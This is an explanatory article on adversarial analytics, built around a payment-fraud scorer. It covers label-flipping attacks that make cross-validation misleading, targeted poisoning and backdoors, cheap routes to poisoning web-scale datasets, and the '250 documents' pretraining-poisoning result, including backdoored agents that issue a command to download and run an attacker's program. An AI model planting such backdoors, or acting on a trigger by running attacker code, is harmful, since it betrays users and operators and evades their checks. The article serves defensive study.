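# Adversarial analytics: how attackers who change data, models or both affect the reliability of deployed systems

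## What adversarial analytics is and how it describes an attacker

Adversarial analytics is the study of systems that turn data into decisions when somebody wants those decisions to be wrong. An analytic system is the whole chain from collected data, through a trained model or a statistic, to a decision, including retraining and evaluation. Such systems produce fraud scores, malware verdicts, spam filtering decisions and road-traffic estimates. Most of the research is called adversarial machine learning, but the wider name is useful because the problem does not depend on a learned model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, includes optimisation, graph analysis, signal processing and ordinary statistics among the methods that need defending.

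Industry analyst Curt Monash's DBMS2 blog post *Adversarial analytics and other topics* lists areas where adversarial analytics is used: payment fraud, click fraud, spam, web search, algorithmic trading, money-laundering and national security. The list also includes governments that use analytics to catch people evading censorship. Those people are the "attackers" in that case, so the term describes a role and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Monash says such work is hard because "your adversary actively wants you to get the wrong answer", which applies to all of these cases.

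The field's first formal treatment dealt with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that standard filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Methods for concept drift, the change of data over time, do not address this problem because they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled filtering as a game in which a spammer alters a message only when the benefit of getting through exceeds the cost of the alteration. They assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek soon called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, correcting the many later papers that date it to 2014, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep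 neural networks. They also point out that spammers had been hiding their text inside images since 2005.

Sandia's project, Counter Adversarial Data Analytics, started in April 2013 with $1.25 million for 18 months. Kegelmeyer (2014) explained its premise to an advisory board in *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*: the laboratory often has to rely on data that its adversaries can influence extensively, and it cannot keep them out. One early finding was that tentative attacks can help the defender, so an attacker has to commit resources to do damage. Kegelmeyer later recalled that there were six relevant papers to cite in 2013 and 400,000 by February 2023. The second figure probably reflects a very loose search, since NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted a little over 11,000 on the main preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

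### A payment-fraud scorer from end to end

Suppose a scorer handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The fraud count is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. The EU's banking regulator reported €4.2 billion of fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all transactions (EBA, 2025), but that rate is based on the amount of money rather than the number of payments, and it covers bank transfers as well as cards.

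Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a fraud-detection system based on one that their industrial partner used routinely. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card within milliseconds. The system then applies blocking rules, which are simple if-then statements that investigators write by hand, and the bank authorises any payment that passes. After authorisation, the system adds aggregated features to the record, such as the cardholder's average spending or the place of the last purchase, and runs a learned model that estimates the probability of fraud. The payments with the highest scores become alerts. Investigators telephone the cardholders and block any card that turns out to be compromised. Newer systems can also text the cardholder directly, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud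 detection system*. In this design, a high score usually comes too late to stop the payment, but it can stop the fraudster from using the card again.

The investigators' verdicts are labels, the recorded answers ("fraud" or "genuine") that the model learns from. They arrive quickly but cover few payments. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge, sometimes weeks later. Every payment that nobody disputes within a set time, such as a month, is labelled "genuine" by default and enters the training data.

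Training fits the model to these labelled records, and validation measures its errors on records withheld from training. This produces a model file containing a long list of learned numbers, called weights, which a server loads to score live payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that operators usually retrain the model once a day so that the next day's model learns from the newest verdicts.

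An attacker can reach this chain at every link, though hardly any single attacker can reach them all.

| Stage | Who might reach it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who makes payments, including a dishonest merchant | Which records exist |
| Labelling | Cardholders who file false disputes; an insider among the investigators | The recorded answers |
| Training | An insider; the supplier of a software library | The training code or its settings |
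| Validation | Anyone who can edit the test records | The error that the operator sees |
| Model file | An insider with write access; an outside supplier | The weights |
| Serving | The company that hosts the model | Which model really runs |
| Live inputs | Anyone with a stolen card | Amount, time and merchant |
| Feedback | Everyone who can reach collection or labelling | Tomorrow's training data |

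The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Retraining keeps the scorer up to date with new kinds of fraud, but it also gives attackers a continuing opportunity to shape what the scorer learns. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made this point early about systems that keep learning, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and noted that the operator may have trouble noticing if the pressure is gradual.

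### Measured error and true error

Write f(x) for the system's decision on a payment x, y for the truth about that payment, and ỹ for its recorded label. Then:

- measured error = the share of validation records for which f(x) ≠ ỹ;
- true error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a payment from live traffic.

Reliability depends on the true error, but the operator sees only the measured error. For fraud, it makes sense to compute both as a miss rate, the share of frauds that the scorer fails to flag, because a scorer that passed every payment would miss every fraud yet be wrong on only 0.1% of payments. If a validation set holds 1,000 frauds and the scorer misses 200, the measured miss rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

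That small margin covers only bad luck in sampling. We can infer little from it about live payments unless the data the model will be used on resemble its training data and the labels are correct, two assumptions that Kegelmeyer (2017) spells out in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*. Barreno and colleagues call the first assumption stationarity. Model builders worry about it a good deal, since data drift even without an enemy. Kegelmeyer suspects that they appreciate the second assumption less.

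The second assumption can fail without a break-in. Suppose that one day the scorer misses 300 of 1,000 frauds, and that cardholders dispute 200 of those but never notice the other 100. A month later, those 100 are still recorded as genuine payments. The operator therefore counts 900 frauds and 200 misses, and reports a miss rate of 22% when the true rate is 30%. The next model then trains on 100 frauds labelled as genuine.

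Operators have a partial check for each assumption. A two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution, can compare live payments with training payments. A trusted holdout is a small test set whose records and labels somebody has independently verified and kept out of the attacker's reach. Operators can use it to measure error without relying on everyday labels.

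### Writing down the attacker

Whether either check is enough depends on the attacker. An adversary model is a written statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. Those five headings come from Kegelmeyer's 2023 talk, which advises projects to spend 1% of their initial budget on writing an adversary model. Eugenio was still teaching the headings at Sandia a year later (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). Biggio and Roli use a similar scheme without a separate heading for costs. The extra heading seems useful, at least for crimes that people commit for money.

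Kegelmeyer argues that describing an attacker under the five headings exposes silly assumptions. Much of the early work on fooling image classifiers assumes an attacker who knows every internal parameter of the model and can change any pixel by any amount, but must keep the change invisible to a human. Few real attackers fit that description. Kegelmeyer contrasts this with an attack on hospital scans that researchers showed to be realistic, in which the goal is to have one particular patient misdiagnosed with lung cancer. The attacker knows what healthy and cancerous scans look like and can intercept images inside the hospital, but must plant malware there to do so. The malware then draws a convincing tumour into the chosen scan.

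The same form can describe a fraudster with a batch of stolen cards, whose goal is to have as many fraudulent payments as possible pass as genuine before the cards run out. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note that these payments need not look innocent to a person, since investigators see only the few that the system flags. They assume that the fraudster may know the principles of the system, including how it builds its features, but not the weights, which change with retraining. The fraudster normally doesn't know the card's past payments either, and so can't compute the aggregated features. Some earlier studies assumed that the attacker could get that history through malware on the victim's device, but this is much harder than stealing a card.

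A fraudster's capabilities are modest. They can pick the amount but can't change the card's fixed features or its history. Tampering with the training data looks harder still. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, written with the payments company Worldline, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter, because a production system handles so many. In the running example, a gang would need to make 10,000 payments to supply 1% of one day's records. They acknowledge that retraining can give recent data disproportionate weight, which would make tampering easier. The volume argument is also incomplete because frauds are rare. The 100 undisputed frauds above are only one in 10,000 of that day's records, but they are a tenth of its fraud examples.

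Costs shape the rest of the attack, because the fraudster has to buy cards and can't reuse one that has been blocked. Feedback is also slow and unclear, since a payment that goes through today can still lead investigators to block the card tomorrow. Suppose a €500 purchase always gets the card blocked afterwards, while €80 purchases tend to escape notice. A cautious fraudster, making the same kind of calculation as the spammer from 2004, gives up €420 each time but comes out ahead if the card survives for seven purchases.

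The last element is the fraudster's strategy. The fraudster has no private copy of the scorer to practise on, so every experiment is a real payment with a real card. The sensible plan is to use a few cards to find a pattern that passes, then use that pattern heavily until it stops working. Lunghi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because testing uses up cards that could have earned money, and a pattern that took too long to find may fail once the operator retrains the scorer.

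### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker touches

The fraudster wants particular payments to pass, while other attackers care more about what the operator believes. Kegelmeyer's 2017 article separates three goals. They are easiest to tell apart by how each changes a scorer's measured and true miss rates, which in this example both start at 20%.

A quality attack makes a good model look bad. The measured miss rate might rise to 45% while the true rate stays near 20%, so the bank stops using a useful model or wastes months repairing it. Barreno and colleagues had described a similar attack that causes so many errors that administrators switch the system off. Unlike that attack, a quality attack can work even when the errors are only apparent.

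A confidence attack makes a bad model look good. The measured error rate stays at 20% while the true error rate rises to 45%, so the bank deploys the scorer and trusts it. Kegelmeyer, in *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning*, rates this as the worse of the two attacks. Changing labels alone can be enough to cause it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker seeks a specific outcome for specific inputs. For example, a ring might commit 20 of the day's 1,000 frauds. The scorer would ordinarily miss about 4 of those 20. If the ring gets all 20 through, total misses rise from 200 to 216, and the true miss rate rises from 20% to 21.6%. This increase is hardly more than chance variation, so an operator who watches only the average would struggle to detect the attack, even with perfect labels.

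Any of these goals can be pursued by changing the data, the model, or both.

 The sorting goes by what the attacker touches, since a successful attack on the training data changes the model in the end as well.

Attackers can change either training data or live data. Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training records to change what a model learns. Label tampering is a form of data poisoning that alters only the recorded answers. Attackers can also cause adversarial drift, a change in live data in response to the deployed model, as when fraudsters all move to €80 purchases.

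To change the model, an attacker needs access to its file or the server it runs on. An insider might edit the weights, or a hosting company might run a different or altered model instead of the one the bank chose, tested or paid for, which is called model substitution. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can add one by poisoning training records or by editing weights.

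An insider who attacks both the data and the model could plant a model that passes payments to one merchant and edit the validation records to hide the weakness. Checking that the model file is unchanged since training cannot reveal poisoned training records, because the model was already trained on them, and clean training data do not protect against someone swapping the file. Defenders therefore need provenance for both data and models, meaning verifiable records of where they came from and what people did to them.

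A fixed threat is an attack that is chosen without considering the defence and doesn't change once the defence is in place. A test against such attacks is a static evaluation. An adaptive attacker learns about the defence and chooses the next move in response, so an adaptive evaluation has to redesign the attack to account for the defence.

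## Tampered labels and misleading validation scores

Kegelmeyer's group at Sandia changed only the labels to carry out a confidence attack on a standard learning method, which they checked in the standard way.

The standard check is cross-validation. The operator divides the training records into, say, ten equal parts, trains a model on nine of them and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. Each record then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, and the measured accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the recorded labels. Cross-validation can catch a model that has only memorised its training records, but it does not protect against wrong labels, because the labels used for scoring come from the same source as those used for training.

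The learning method was an ensemble of bagged decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment exceeds €200, until it reaches an answer. Bagging trains many trees, each on a different random sample of the records, and combines their answers by vote. Voting cancels out many of the erratic mistakes that single trees make. In the 2014 briefing, Kegelmeyer compared a "sage" who sees all the data with experts who see varied subsets and "bozos" who each see a tiny fraction. The bozos did best, followed by the experts and then the sage.

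Practitioners expect cross-validation to give a useful, if slightly optimistic, estimate of accuracy on new data, and an ensemble to beat the average tree in it. Kegelmeyer says people rarely examine these expectations because both have held so consistently.

### Sandia's label-flipping experiment

The training data were 500 product inspection records, roughly half passes and half fails. The Sandia team flipped more and more of the labels, rebuilt the ensemble each time, and plotted three curves: the cross-validated accuracy on the training records, the ensemble's accuracy on separate test data, and the average accuracy of a single tree on the same test data. The ensemble's test accuracy stands in for true accuracy.

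When the team flipped labels at random, they had to change nearly 200 of the 500 before true accuracy dropped noticeably. But cross-validated accuracy fell almost linearly from the start, so random flipping amounts to a mild quality attack.

The team then grouped similar records into clusters, put the clusters in random order, and flipped every label in one cluster before starting the next. This requires access to the records but no knowledge of the model. True accuracy fell almost linearly while validation accuracy stayed roughly flat, and the ensemble did no better than its average tree. After 100 flips, true accuracy was about 60%, not much better than a coin toss, but validation accuracy was still about 90%. In a talk abstract, Kegelmeyer calls cross-validation "actually deceptive" under this kind of tampering.

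The 2014 briefing also describes an attack on statistically significant records, which lowers accuracy faster and with fewer flipped labels. Clustering is useful to an attacker mainly because it hides the damage. *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2018) still uses the cluster attack, there called "brute clustering", as the main example of label tampering, and credits it to a Sandia report of May 2015. The published curves cover one small dataset and one learning method, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Kegelmeyer's questions in 2014 included whether such attacks are realistic and what happens with simpler classifiers.

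### Why flipping whole clusters works

Suppose, in an idealised case, that 1,000 records fall into 50 well-separated clusters of 20. Every record in a cluster has the same true answer, and the model gives each cluster its most common label. The attacker flips 200 labels.

If the attacker flips four of the 20 labels in every cluster, the model still learns the right answer from the other 16 and makes no mistakes on live data, but validation counts an error for every held-out record with a flipped label. If the attacker instead flips every label in ten clusters, the model learns the wrong answer for all ten. Validation shows no errors there because the held-out records in those clusters have the same wrong labels.

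| 20% of labels flipped | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random inside each cluster | 100% | 80% |
| As whole clusters | 80% | 100% |

With two possible labels, validation records an error when either the prediction or the label is wrong, but not when both are. So:

measured error = e + τ − 2b

Here e is the model's true error on those records, τ is the share of flipped labels, and b is the share of records on which the model and the label are both wrong. Scattered flips leave e and b at zero in this example, so the measured error is 0 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, or 20%. Flipping whole clusters raises both e and b to 0.2, so the measured error is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

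In real data such as Sandia's, clusters border on one another, so a tree that fits a flipped cluster can also misclassify records in neighbouring clusters. The formula also can't account for the whole gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy. If validation accuracy is 90% and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the model must still be right about at least 70% of the training records. A true accuracy of 60% suggests that the test data were harder than the training data, or that the 90% and 60% figures are rough readings from a curve.

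A common way of estimating how many labels are wrong fails for the same reason. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that trains on one half of a noisy dataset and tests on the other. If there are two classes and a fraction τ of the labels are wrong, the expected accuracy is (1 − τ)² + τ², or 68% when τ is 20%. The operator uses this formula to estimate τ from the measured accuracy. The method assumes that both halves have the same rates of confusion between classes, and it doesn't account for where in the data the errors lie. After the idealised cluster attack, the accuracy would be 100%, and the operator would conclude that every label was correct.

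*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) gives a theoretical explanation of why the location of label errors matters so much. Learning algorithms often stay accurate when errors are spread evenly over the data, but even a few errors can sharply reduce accuracy if they are in places where the boundary between the classes can move. Methods designed to tolerate wrong labels also lost accuracy in such cases.

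*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small validation set with wrong labels is reliable for choosing between models, because the model that agrees best with the noisy labels is also close to the best on the true ones. That can be right when the errors are scattered, but in the cluster example the model with a perfect score is wrong a fifth of the time. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives a less extreme example, an image dataset in which 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. The classifier that scored higher on the noisy validation labels (46.5% against 45.9%) was less accurate on the true labels (65.8% against 69.9%), so an operator relying on the noisy score would have deployed the worse one.

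For the payment-fraud scorer, suppose that 150 of a day's 1,000 frauds follow one pattern, small purchases of game credit. A corrupt investigator labels all the flagged ones legitimate, and cardholders overlook the rest, so none of the 150 are recorded as fraud. The next model learns that the pattern is harmless and passes all 150. It also misses 20% of the other 850 frauds (170). Validation includes only those 850 as frauds, so the measured miss rate is 20%, the same as before the attack. The true rate is 320 in 1,000, or 32%.

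If the same 150 false labels were spread across every kind of fraud, the model would probably still flag about 120 of the mislabelled payments. The operator could then investigate the payments where the model's scores disagreed with the recorded labels.

### What a trusted holdout costs

The remedy is a trusted holdout, and its cost depends on how precise an answer the operator wants. For n randomly chosen records and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

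1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 checked records and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many records, so a margin of 2 points needs about 1,540 and a margin of 1 point needs about 6,150. Exposing gross tampering takes far fewer. If a model gets 60% of 30 checked records right, the margin is about 17.5 points, which is narrow enough to reject a validation score of 90%.

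Only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent in the running example, so finding 200 frauds by random sampling would mean checking about 200,000 payments. Checking mostly high-scoring payments would take less work, but it would tend to miss the frauds that a tampered model passes, because those have low scores. A reasonable compromise is to sample from every range of scores, at a lower rate for low scores, and weight the results to match live traffic. The estimate for low-scoring frauds will still be rough.

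Labels need careful checking even when no attacker is involved. The MIT study *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in ten of the most cited test sets, according to Jercich in *Label errors abound in the most common AI test sets*. A holdout set with that error rate would lower a perfect model's measured accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

An attacker can compromise a holdout in less obvious ways than editing its labels. The corrupt investigator might be one of the people who check it. An attacker who can read the holdout but not change it could limit the tampering to kinds of payment that are missing from it. A kind that makes up 0.5% of traffic has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200 payments, so many kinds may be missing.

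The operator can also make the holdout's scores unreliable by using it too often. If the operator tests 20 equally good models with unrelated errors on the 200 records and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average. The holdout also becomes outdated. Frauds that investigators verified in January are of little use for testing whether a model detects a pattern that appeared in June, so the operator has to keep adding new records, and those come from live traffic that attackers help to shape.

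### Finding and repairing flipped labels

An operator can't tell from a poor holdout score which training labels to fix. To find them, Sandia used an ensemble of several outlier measures, each of which scores how badly a record fits in with the rest of the data. Kegelmeyer demonstrated the method on data with 15% of the labels flipped. A second step then corrected the labels wherever the method detected tampering. The briefing claims only that this "can help remediate some attacks".

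More recently, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) measured what share of label errors remains after this kind of repair, although no attacker designed the errors they studied. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, they assumed that an expert checks as many records as there are wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, and corrects every error found.

One of their datasets contained card payments, rebalanced so that a third were fraudulent. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels produced about 221 wrong labels among 1,107 training records. The best methods left 11.5% of these errors in place, or about 25. Confident Learning, a popular method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for another, left about 36%, or roughly 80, when it used cross-validated predictions. On three image datasets with real labelling errors, the best method for each left between 12.6% and 33%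 of them in place.

The most consistent method in that benchmark averages a neural network's predictions throughout training and flags records where the average strongly favours a label other than the recorded one. It works because networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise individual labelling mistakes.

Outlier detectors that ignore labels fare worse. In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) combined eight detectors and trained a small network to weight them based on each dataset's properties. The combination performed about as well as Confident Learning on average, but the two detectors that look only for unusual records and ignore the labels were largely uninformative. This makes sense, since an ordinary payment with a false label is still an ordinary payment. A useful ensemble of outlier measures therefore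 has to measure how unusual a record is *for its label*.

Even then, these methods depend on most similar records having correct labels. Neither benchmark included an attacker who flips the labels of whole clusters. In the idealised case, these methods cannot detect such an attack, because every flipped label matches the neighbouring labels and the model's prediction.

Repairing labels automatically could help the attacker. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu proposed a defence in *Label sanitization against label flipping poisoning attacks*. According to a summary by the online-learning organisation eCampusOntario, it relabels a record when a large enough majority of its nearest neighbours share a label. If the attacker has flipped 80% of the labels in a cluster and the threshold is 70%, the defence will flip most of the remaining correct labels too.

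Correcting accidental label errors can improve a model. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports a medical-imaging example in which retraining on corrected labels cut test errors by 33.8%. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examines 870,514 app records. Each label recorded whether an app had disappeared from the store, but not whether Google had removed it for breaking the rules or the developer had withdrawn it. Three detectors all flagged 7,598 apps as suspicious, but leaving these out of the training data did not improve the model, and the more apps the researchers removed, the worse it did.

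Some evidence suggested that the detectors had found real errors. Among removals that two malware scanners supported, the suspicious apps appeared at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate. The disappointing result may have occurred because the test labels had the same defect as the training labels. If the test labels record only whether an app disappeared, a model that gets better at recognising rule-breaking will not score higher for it. Undisputed frauds would cause the same problem for an operator who cleaned the scorer's training data and then evaluated the result on everyday labels.

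### Telling tampering from mistakes

In 2014, Kegelmeyer's group was also working on a statistical test to distinguish "random vs sentient label noise". Clustered errors are not necessarily a sign of an attack, because accidental errors cluster too. In an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oyen points out that many labelling errors are correlated with some feature of the data. Photographs of huskies, for instance, might be mistaken for drawings more often than other photographs because the dogs are fuzzy and often grey.

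Statistical tests can detect some of these patterns. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* presents a test for whether errors affect one class more than another, given a set of records whose true chance of belonging to either class is known to be about even. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) prove that a new statistical test can detect any poisoning that is effective by their definition. Neither test establishes intent. If a badly worded form leads investigators to close every game-credit alert as genuine, the training data will look the same as if somebody had bribed them to do so. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know who entered each label, when, and on what evidence.

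## Poisoned records that leave ordinary accuracy intact

Flipping whole clusters of labels makes a model wrong about ordinary inputs, so a trusted holdout set can expose the damage if it includes enough inputs of the affected kind. An attacker who can add whole records can instead aim for a model that handles ordinary inputs as well as before and fails only on inputs the attacker chooses.

### One optimisation inside another

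Researchers usually describe data poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. Let D be the clean training records, P the records that the attacker adds, and w the model's weights. The operator trains as usual:

w*(P) = the w that minimises the training loss on D and P together.

The attacker anticipates this and looks for

the P that maximises A(w*(P)),

where A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, and P can contain only as many records as the attacker can afford. The inner problem is just honest training. The operator's code can be flawless and still produce the model that the attacker wanted.

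Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied a small version of this problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin between them as it can. Records far from the boundary on the correct side have no effect on its position, so a single well-placed record can affect the boundary far more than its share of the data suggests.

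In one poisoning attack, the attacker sought to increase the model's loss on a validation set they had drawn. The attacker copied a real record, flipped its label, and moved the copy in small steps, each in the direction that increased the loss fastest. The trained boundary shifts smoothly as the copy moves, so the attacker can calculate that direction instead of retraining the model to test each guess.

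The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a single random label flip did. Adding more images raised it further, although results varied widely between runs because the datasets were small.

This was close to a worst case, since the attacker knew the learning method and the training data and could choose the added record's label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption often fails, because a spammer can send any message but can't decide how the recipient will mark it. Controlling the label is easier in payment fraud, where an attacker can get a charge labeled "genuine" by paying with their own card and not disputing it.

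An error rate of 15–20% would stand out on any clean test set. To avoid notice, the attacker needs a different A.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

In targeted poisoning, the attacker's objective, A, rewards wrong answers on one or a few particular inputs, which the attacker doesn't have to alter. In a backdoor attack, A rewards wrong answers on any input that contains the trigger. A stealthy attacker also adds a penalty to A for losing accuracy on other inputs.

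Researchers have to measure success differently for targeted attacks and backdoors. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way of cleaning poisoned image data, repeats each targeted attack 20 times with different target images. For backdoors, it measures the success rate over a whole test set with the trigger added, and reports accuracy on clean images separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the simplest kind of trigger, a small white square in the corner of an image. It also needs two test sets, one with the square and one without, but an operator who doesn't know about the square has only the set without it.

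An ordinary test set does little to reveal a backdoor. If a share q of the test records contain the trigger, and the backdoor changes the model's answers only on those records, it can raise the measured error by at most q. In a test set collected before the attacker started using the trigger, q is zero.

Even a fresh test set may not reveal a backdoor. Suppose the ring behind 20 of the day's 1,000 frauds uses a backdoor to get them all through. A new test set of 200 verified frauds would contain only about four of them. The expected number of misses would rise from 40 to 43, but the actual number typically varies by about 6 through chance alone.

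The poisoned records need not do much harm to the model's other answers either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove this for an idealised case. If a share ε of the training data is poisoned and the loss is smooth, the best weights move roughly in proportion to ε. But the loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it raises that loss only roughly in proportion to ε². Halving the poisoned share therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. In the language models they trained, the damage followed a fractional power of ε, which the smooth theory does not predict. They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. They measured only general quality, not whether a backdoor worked.

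*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured both backdoor success and ordinary accuracy in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise an existing model. With 23 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Average accuracy on clean test data stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every level of poisoning, up to 50 examples, and a standard test report showed no meaningful difference between a clean adapter and a thoroughly poisoned one.

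### How outsiders get records into a training set

Outsiders can supply training data to any service that learns from its users' ratings or corrections, as they can with the fraud scorer. Companies that fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) often buy those examples from contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that an attacker could get hired as one of these contractors, but that few people have studied how practical this would be.

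An attacker can poison web data without inside access. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them decides which images appear at those addresses.

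Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $1,000 worth of expired domains would give an attacker control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset's images, depending on which of ten datasets was targeted. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini describes buying such domains and gaining control of 0.01% of each dataset. The buyer can't change the images' captions, which restricts what a model can learn from them, and published hashes (digital fingerprints of the original files) would reveal that the images had been replaced.

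Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because its periodic snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before anyone reverts it. The edit then stays in that snapshot permanently.

Most training text for language models comes from the wider web, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments an attacker left on other people's pages would end up in training data. They did this without posting anything, by replacing comments in pages that a public web archive had already collected and running those pages through the same kind of processing that developers use.

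| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to comment on about 190,000 pages. This estimate may be optimistic, because the first row counts every page with comments, including any where a stranger can't easily post. Advertisements were useless for this purpose because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

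### 250 documents at every model size

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. If that percentage determines whether an attack succeeds, large models are relatively safe, because their developers use so much text that an attacker could not plausibly supply even 0.1% of it.

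To test this, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, typically about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers ran every combination three times. They measured the effect by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

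The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

When a 600-million-parameter model was trained on the standard amount of text, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of that text. This was more than 20 times their share in the previous case, but the attack was about equally effective.

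The researchers found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

Later training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly. The researchers continued this clean training for at least 1,700 more steps and found that the rate of decline depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples earlier. They had only three such cases and drew no firm conclusion.

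The study left some large gaps. It did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. It also did not test behaviour much more complicated than producing gibberish, such as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) taking harmful actions. It included no models with more than 13 billion parameters.

The number 250 can't be applied directly to the fraud scorer, which is a different kind of model trained on different data. But the result weakens the argument that a busy system is safe because it dilutes an attacker's payments. If the number of poisoned records matters rather than their share of the data, a gang may not need to supply 1% of the day's records.

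### Agents and later training

*SilentCall* (2026), one of two studies from that year that tested agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. Again, the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether the backdoor took hold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

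Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

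The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and in about half of all individual attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 10.5% of prompts. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

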